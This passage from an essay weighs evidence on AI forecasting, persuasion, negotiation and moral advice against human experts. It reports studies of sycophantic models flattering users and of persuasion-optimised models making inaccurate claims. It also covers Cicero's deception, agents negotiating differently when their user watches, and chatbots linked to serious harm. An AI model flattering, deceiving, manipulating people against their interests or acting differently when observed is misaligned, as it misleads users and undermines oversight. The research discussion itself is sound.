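On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 36%, so forecasters start with a summary of what many other people think. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, which suggests it mostly repeated them.

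Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by always copying the market price. The calculation uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale where perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. On 11 August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 70.9%. The superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi's system 76.6%, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying the price would have.

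The institute's own simple models scored about 68 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. These models can't search the news, so the result is weak evidence of what Cassi's system could do without a price. But it shows that a score on market questions can come almost entirely from other people's judgement.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price. Considering those two separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. So Cassi's system probably adds information beyond the market price, as the superforecasters do.

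The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system only equalled the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. A 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs. The Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to tell whether the superforecasters were more accurate or only more confident.

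### Metaculus Pros and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus has humans and machines answer the same new questions at the same time. In February 2026, it projected that AI models would outperform its ordinary users by April 2026 and its Pros, a group of its best forecasters, by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

The latest comparison with the Pros ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of leading AI systems, or bots, into another. The two teams answered 99 questions on subjects including politics, business, science and sport. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

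For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a/b, where a is the probability the bots gave to the outcome that occurred and b is the probability the Pros gave it. If the Pros gave that outcome 70%, the bots would score about −20 for giving it 57% and about −1.4 for giving it 69%. The table adds four earlier results from *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of its research.

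| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The Pros won again in 2026, but by a margin small enough that it could be due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number, although there were only 21 of those. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot, so some of the bots' success came from combining their forecasts.

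The 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the previous one, on about the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts must have become more alike. Better bots are one reason, but Pros also use language models for research, which means the human forecasts are now partly AI work.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to anyone. In spring 2026, an AI system from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a human forecaster who works with the company. On 5 September, an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and others took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been on a particular ship.

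Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Good forecasting systems may now be easy to build, or luck may have strongly affected the top rankings. One win is weak evidence either way, since even a flawless forecaster can lose a single contest.

The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which presumably favours a machine that can check the news all day. The comparison with the Pros was close to a draw, and it is better evidence about judgement because it scores each side's forecast at a single moment.

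Forecasting companies also point to their profits. Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Someone making only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But prediction markets have millions of users, and only the winners make the news. His profit is some evidence of skill, though a record of forecasts published in advance would be better evidence.

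### What the machines do better

AI's main advantage is speed. In Telling the Future, the forecaster who works with Preseen says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another. The forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because the proper analysis would take too long.

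AI developers can also test a system on past events. They give it only the information available before the event, ask for a forecast, and then change its instructions and try again. People can't practice this way on an election they remember, because they can't forget the result. However, these tests easily go wrong, because an old article may contain a later correction or the model may have seen the result in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* discounts several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions whose answers were already public. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results don't have this problem.

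Cost matters as much as accuracy to many people who need forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes about a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A system that only equals superforecasters could improve decisions considerably, because people now make most decisions without a superforecast.

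### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that the best humans are already nearly as accurate as this randomness allows.

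The 2026 results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored too close together to tell which was better. The Cup was a win for AI, but it was a single contest against mixed opposition. None of these contests was restricted to geopolitics, and none included the opponents Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, a trained team that discusses each question and uses software. The closest was Metaculus's team of Pros, which narrowly beat the bots.

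The results weaken the pessimistic view that AI would struggle even to match human forecasters. The bot team's deficit against the Pros fell from 20 points to about one in less than a year. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend suggested that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, and the institute reported parity in July.

If humans are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI systems should level off at about their current accuracy. Otherwise, they should become clearly more accurate than humans over the next year or two. In both cases, AI systems would be about as accurate as humans when they first catch up, so equal accuracy in 2026 doesn't show which view is right.

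Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't say how large a lead would be "meaningful", which makes their prediction harder to test. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score would hardly change a government's plans, but it could be worth a great deal to a hedge fund that makes thousands of bets.

### Chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue more generally that no amount of intelligence can predict very far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results.

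Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every day. An error that starts at e grows to e × 2^t after t days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit, L. The forecast therefore lasts log₂(L/e) days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days. Adding another ten days requires measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

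Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be. Even if someone could locate everything in the atmosphere to within the width of an atom, an error that doubled daily would grow to 1,000 kilometres in about 53 days. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster, so the forecast would fail sooner. Heninger and Johnson say that today's weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

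A superintelligence would be subject to the same arithmetic. It might still predict statistics that people can't, just as we know that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. But the long-run behaviour of some chaotic systems also changes unpredictably, which makes even their averages hard to forecast.

It is unclear how far chaos limits the prediction of world events. Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it likely that some important human behaviour is unpredictable as a result. It is still unknown whether small errors grow this way in a whole brain or society. Institutions often dampen small disturbances. For example, minor events in a campaign don't change the date of an election, though a close result could depend on a storm that nobody could have predicted a month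 earlier.

Sotala accepts that similar limits apply to predicting societies, but doubts that humans are near them. Mellers found that superforecasters could see about five times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters, which supports Sotala's view of ordinary forecasters. The finding doesn't show how much further ahead anyone could see than a superforecaster.

Better evidence can also improve political forecasts more than the weather example suggests. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend a weather forecast by only ten days, but many political questions have an answer that somebody already knows. A general may have decided last week whether to attack, and a machine that found one reliable sign of his decision could greatly improve its forecast. It would need access to that sign, though, which it couldn't get by thinking harder about newspaper reports.

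### Acting without a forecast

An agent may be able to get what it wants even where prediction is impossible. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep hitting it towards the parts of the table where she has control.

An error that doubles daily grows about a billionfold in 30 days if nobody intervenes. An agent that measures the system every day and corrects the error before it doubles again needs to predict only one day ahead. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can also make it easier to steer, because a small push now has a large effect later.

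An agent can steer a system only if it can observe the system, predict the effects of its interventions, and keep intervening. If it loses contact for a few weeks, the errors grow again. Other agents may also resist, and they don't need to be as intelligent if they can react faster. To steer an economy, a machine would also need a great deal of power over it, not just the ability to give better advice.

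Good planning can reduce the need for both prediction and control. Suppose a farmer thinks the next season is equally likely to be wet or dry. One crop earns 100 points in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, and another does the opposite. Either crop earns 50 points on average, and a perfect forecast would raise that to 100. If the farmer thinks of a hardy crop that earns 70 in any weather, she gets two-fifths of the benefit of a perfect forecast without predicting the weather.

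A superintelligence could therefore make better decisions than people even where it can't make better forecasts. If it predicted elections no better than a good team of people, it could still choose better policies by thinking of options that work whoever wins. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup don't test the ability to think of such options, because they supply the questions and score only the probabilities.

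### Forecasting the effects of a decision

People choosing between policies need to know what would happen under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes three kinds of question: ordinary forecasts, such as whether the Democrats will win the next US election; conditional forecasts, such as how likely a bad economy is if they win; and causal forecasts, such as whether their winning would make the economy worse.

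The probability of a bad economy if the Democrats win can differ from the probability that electing them would cause one. Voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may stay bad for a while afterwards. A bad economy would then be more likely after a Democratic win than after a Republican one, even if Democratic policies helped. Someone who treated an accurate conditional forecast as advice could therefore vote the wrong way.

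AI systems are less proven on these questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Causal forecasts are harder to score because, as with bail decisions, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, for example if an election had gone the other way. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. This lets them check causal forecasts about the game, though it is far simpler than the world.

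Forecasters can't learn from mistakes in long-range forecasts until years later. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in these forecasts, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

When change is rapid, forecasters may also go wrong by starting from how often similar things happened before, a method that usually works. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Even calibrated forecasters will see one in twenty such events happen, so a single miss proves little. But Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and if they have all made the same mistake, combining more of their forecasts won't correct it.

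## Persuasion and negotiation

Persuasion, unlike forecasting, can succeed even when it moves someone from a better opinion to a worse one. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills, and researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly than most other social skills. AI systems now outperform human experts at persuading strangers in text conversations, apparently because they can write so much so quickly.

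### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect was the change in participants' opinions beyond the change in the control group.

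The AI persuaders were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade people by giving them information. The human experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited ordinary people at random, and selected the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The top performer in each group except the random one won £1,000.

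| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, eight hours' research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

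Even the best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters gained only about one point, which could be due to chance, whereas Go professionals improved markedly once they could study a superhuman program's moves.

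When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the changes in opinion had faded substantially, whether the persuader had been human or AI.

### Speed, facts and reading the other person

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and were ready in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

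At human speed, then, the AI was about as good as an elite debater at choosing what to say, but no better. The rest of its advantage came from saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues think facts are what matter. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how much opinions changed.

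The coached debaters' results don't quite fit this explanation. The debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Either the debaters chose better facts or they did something else well that counting claims doesn't measure. Slowing the AI also reduced the total amount of text it wrote, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving more facts from the effect of saying more.

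Personal tailoring seems to matter much less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Giving models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and also training some of them on data about people's age, gender and politics, made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive. Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener, appealing to their moral values and drawing out their experiences ("deep canvassing"), did worse than the basic instruction.

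But a model can also adapt to someone by responding to what they say, without knowing anything about them beforehand. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this is because conversations are longer than 200 words, but answering the person's objections probably helps too. Adapting to the other person may therefore contribute to AI's persuasiveness even if a personal profile adds little.

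Typing put the human debaters at a disadvantage. They wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. They also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. In a spoken debate, humans could give facts more than four times as fast, and the AI would have to slow down enough for people to follow. Nobody has run this comparison with speech, where the AI's lead could be smaller. Face-to-face conversation might help humans further, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video had only a small advantage over text for political messages.

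This also limits what a superintelligence could gain by saying more. Seven AI replies of 294 words take nearly nine minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute, and the whole conversation lasted about 14. A more intelligent system would have to choose better arguments, because its listener has little time left to read more. Based on the 2025 results, training a model with ten times as much computing power should add about 1.6 points. That is less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size but given different later training.

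### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 conversations, using an AI fact-checker they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of them accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

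The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would change opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have depended on their false claims. One model told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training another set of models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model required to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a better-informed system could be both persuasive and accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were already more accurate than the human persuaders, though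 others were much less accurate.

### Whose decision improves

Persuasion involves two decisions, because the persuader chooses what to say and the other person then chooses what to do. The persuader's choice can be excellent even when the other person's is a mistake.

Suppose a bank sells two investment funds that are identical except that one costs customers £200 a year more. Out of every 100 customers, a salesperson persuades 30 to buy the more expensive fund, and a machine persuades 60. By the bank's standard, the machine makes better decisions, because it brings in an extra £12,000 a year instead of £6,000. The customers lose what the bank gains, so their decisions get worse as the machine gets better at persuading them.

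A persuasion score doesn't show whether people moved toward the better answer. The persuaders in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, and the 2025 study deliberately included positions from both left and right. A system that could move people 13 points in either direction would sometimes move them away from the better answer. When the answer depends on values, as with the monarchy, it may be impossible to say which answer is better.

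Persuasion can improve a decision if it supplies accurate information that someone lacked. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue. They may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot a bad argument. Researchers could test these explanations by giving participants a decision with a known best answer, then counting how many choose it after talking to an honest persuader, a dishonest one or nobody.

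### Persuading people against their own interest

Besides their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The experiments on opinions don't test this prediction, because participants don't act against their self-interest by moving a slider on a survey about the monarchy.

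Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment did test whether people would give up money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence, so the ratio is very uncertain. The difference of 10.8 pence is more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1.

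The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends to what people do with real money, even against professionals raising funds for a cause they know well. It doesn't show that AI can make people act against their interests. Many people want to help children and are glad to have given, and no one could lose more than £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often donate voluntarily. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect on donations, though this doesn't tell us whether anyone regretted their gift.

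*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already refuting them. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than humans in online debates when it had personal information about its opponent. That experiment also measured opinions. The reply's other evidence is more relevant: several suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots contributed, these cases show that AI can influence people in seriously harmful ways. But they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show whether a manipulative human would have had more influence, which is the comparison the prediction is about.

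The prediction is therefore still untested, though it looks weaker than it did in 2025. Randomness limits forecasters, but in persuasion the limit would have to come from people's ability to recognise and protect their own interests. People may well defend those interests more firmly than they hold an opinion about pensions, but some still lose their savings to human fraudsters. A machine can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could do far more damage than one fraudster even if it were no more convincing.

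### When both sides must agree

A negotiator also has to change someone's mind, but each side has its own aims and can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off than no deal. This gives both sides some protection.

The best-known early AI negotiator was Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private, non-binding agreements and then move simultaneously. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, planned its moves and wrote messages to support the plan. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reported on two dozen later games and found that Cicero won mainly through strategy and still had difficulty with persuasion and deception. A good result in a negotiation can therefore come from strategy rather than social skill.

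*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which are programs that update probabilities as they learn how others behave. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although other players often rejected their offers. People and language models gained about the same, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that similar outcomes can therefore hide important differences in how negotiators reach them.

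Those differences matter to the other side. Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100, so a deal creates £40 of value for them to divide. A cautious seller asks for £16 of it and succeeds 95% of the time. A bold one asks for £30 and succeeds half the time. The two sellers gain almost the same on average, £15.20 and £15, but the buyer gains an average of £22.80 from the cautious seller and only £5 from the bold one.

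When two parties have only a price to settle, no negotiator, however intelligent, can do better for both of them. A superintelligence could help both sides more by finding things they value differently. If a buyer would pay £20 extra to have a bicycle today and handing it over today costs the seller £5, adding same-day handover to the deal creates another £15 of value. Finding such exchanges requires judging what each side wants, which either side may hide.

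Language models increasingly negotiate with each other on people's behalf. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. No humans negotiated, so the contest can't show whether AI negotiates better than people. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) finds that an agent negotiates differently when its user is present, so users who watch a few sessions may misjudge how well it represents them the rest of the time.

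### Trust, leadership and promises

Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not hold against a persuader the listener already knows and trusts. A study participant who doubts a claim about pensions can look it up, but an employee who moves abroad because her manager has promised her a promotion has to rely on the manager's character and record.

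Nobody has compared AI with good human leaders at keeping a group working together for years, including after decisions that some members opposed. Such a comparison is difficult partly because leadership is hard to score. A company's profits, for example, depend on luck and competitors as well as on its chief executive.

Keeping promises over years may be the hardest of these skills to test. AI companies replace their models every few months, so it isn't clear whether the next model or the company would have to honour a model's ten-year promise. Even a system that stayed in use and kept its word for five years would have shown only how it behaves under the temptations it had met so far. A business partner would also want to know what it would do if breaking its word became much more profitable.

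## Moral advice and the choice of aims

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also includes general wisdom. Much of what people call wisdom concerns moral questions, such as whether to forgive a brother who stole from you, or which of two patients should get a donated liver. Researchers have no answer key for these questions, and nothing that happens later proves that the brother deserved forgiveness, so they have mostly tested AI's moral advice by asking people how good it seems.

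### A language model against a newspaper ethicist

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments that Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and her colleagues published in 2025. In the first, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgements written by GPT-3.5 or by other people. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

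The second experiment used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. Nine hundred people rated his advice and GPT-4o's, and considered GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this experiment. The raters were laypeople, who might miss flaws that an ethicist would notice, and GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke and colleagues therefore gave an older model, GPT-4, 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. Their raters included business students,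 laypeople and 17 experts, mostly academics with a few clergy.

The two advisers got similar ratings for usefulness. When raters had to choose between two answers without knowing who wrote them, laypeople chose GPT-4's 59.6% of the time and experts chose it 55.5% of the time. The experts made few choices, so the true share they would give GPT-4 could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

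These results, from two models that are now outdated, show that people find a language model's moral advice about as useful as a leading ethicist's, but not that the advice is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average opinion of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's judgement.

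As with METR's open-ended tasks, raters may mark down correct advice from a superintelligence because their own views are mistaken. In 1750, most merchants in a slave-trading port would probably have given low marks to advice to free their slaves.

Style can affect ratings too. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's high ratings to its writing style. Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which they think explains part of its lead. When GPT-4 copied Appiah's style, it had no significant lead in usefulness ratings. This fits their explanation,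 but the model, the dilemmas and the raters also differed between the two comparisons.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Dillion's raters were judging advice to strangers. People who ask about their own quarrels want to hear that they were right, and a model can get good ratings by telling them so. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

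Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such advice. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

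People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by about half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see who apologised outside the study, so the effect on later conduct is unknown.

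People nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated it 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to ask the same adviser again. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared flattery only with criticism, so some of the gap may arise because criticism makes people more apologetic than neutral advice would. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm for anyone who accepts the forum's verdicts.

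Even so, the study shows that people can prefer advice that makes their decisions worse. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore be training them to flatter. An AI adviser can also make people more aware that their beliefs could be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a structured conversation with a language model designed to do this.

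### What researchers mean by wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. These problems can involve values that nobody can put on one scale, possibilities that nobody can list, or a choice that will change what the chooser wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child may face all three.

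Wise people use two kinds of strategy. The first kind deals with the problem itself, often through a rule of thumb such as "put family first" or "avoid the worst case". These rules often conflict, so people need a second kind of strategy to choose between them. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both sensible rules, but they conflict here. To choose between them, the cardiologist has to recognise the limits of her knowledge, seek out another perspective, and see that this patient's history matters more than her seniority.

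Language models are faster than people at giving moral advice, and they have a large memory advantage because they have read far more moral philosophy and letters to advice columns than anyone could. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the study with Meincke, told Scientific American that users can ask a model for advice in the style of Appiah, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. But if the answers conflict, choosing between them still takes judgement.

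Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are weakest at this second kind of strategy, partly because they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Much of their evidence comes from models several generations old.

People have trouble with it too. Igor Grossmann, one of the study's leaders, has found that people reason more wisely about a friend's problems than their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Paradoxical) Wisdom of Solomon*, the difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outsider would. Older adults were no wiser than younger ones about these personal problems. An AI adviser is already an outsider, which should help, but a flattering one loses that advantage by adopting the user's view of a quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person.

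### Measuring wisdom

Researchers can measure some parts of wisdom. They can test whether a model's confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge by checking its calibration, at least on questions that have answers. They can also change a detail in a dilemma and see whether the model's advice changes when it should.

Consistency is another useful check. If an adviser answers no to both "Should I report my brother?" and "Should I stay silent about my brother?", we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes similar experiments that tested whether the wording of a dilemma affected the answers of four language models and 285 people. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a fanatic can also be consistent.

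Another approach is to score the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with scoring guides for moral dilemmas, which 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy helped write. The test also includes 150 scenarios that measure how well a model reasons within each of five moral theories, but high scores under all five would not show which theory is right.

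Written dilemmas may also make the task too easy, because the writer has usually picked out the facts that matter. In life, people have to notice those facts themselves, such as that a colleague has stopped coming to lunch. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) therefore uses new scenarios to compare how well language models and people notice what is morally relevant.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that tests like these are a start, but people will ultimately judge a machine's wisdom by living with it. They also leave open how people would know if an AI system became wiser than humans. Someone less wise than the machine can recognise some of its good advice in hindsight, as adults sometimes do with their parents' advice. But that takes years, and it doesn't work for advice nobody followed.

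### If there are moral facts

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such answers exist, a better reasoner might be better at finding them. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit".

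He later proposed a principle of epistemic deference. According to EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. If that holds for beliefs about physics, it should also hold for moral beliefs, provided there are moral facts.

Suppose that you get 60% of hard moral questions right, that a machine gets 80% right, and that your mistakes are independent of each other. When you disagree on a yes-or-no question, the machine is right about 73% of the time, so you should defer to it. But nobody can measure these percentages without already knowing the right answers. If you think there is an even chance that training distorted the machine's moral views, so that it is right only 40% of the time, its expected accuracy falls to 60%, the same as yours, and you no longer have a reason to prefer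 its answer.

The principle that we should defer to a machine whose moral beliefs are more reliable than ours is therefore hard to dispute. It is also hard to apply, because we would first have to find out whether a particular machine's moral beliefs are more reliable.

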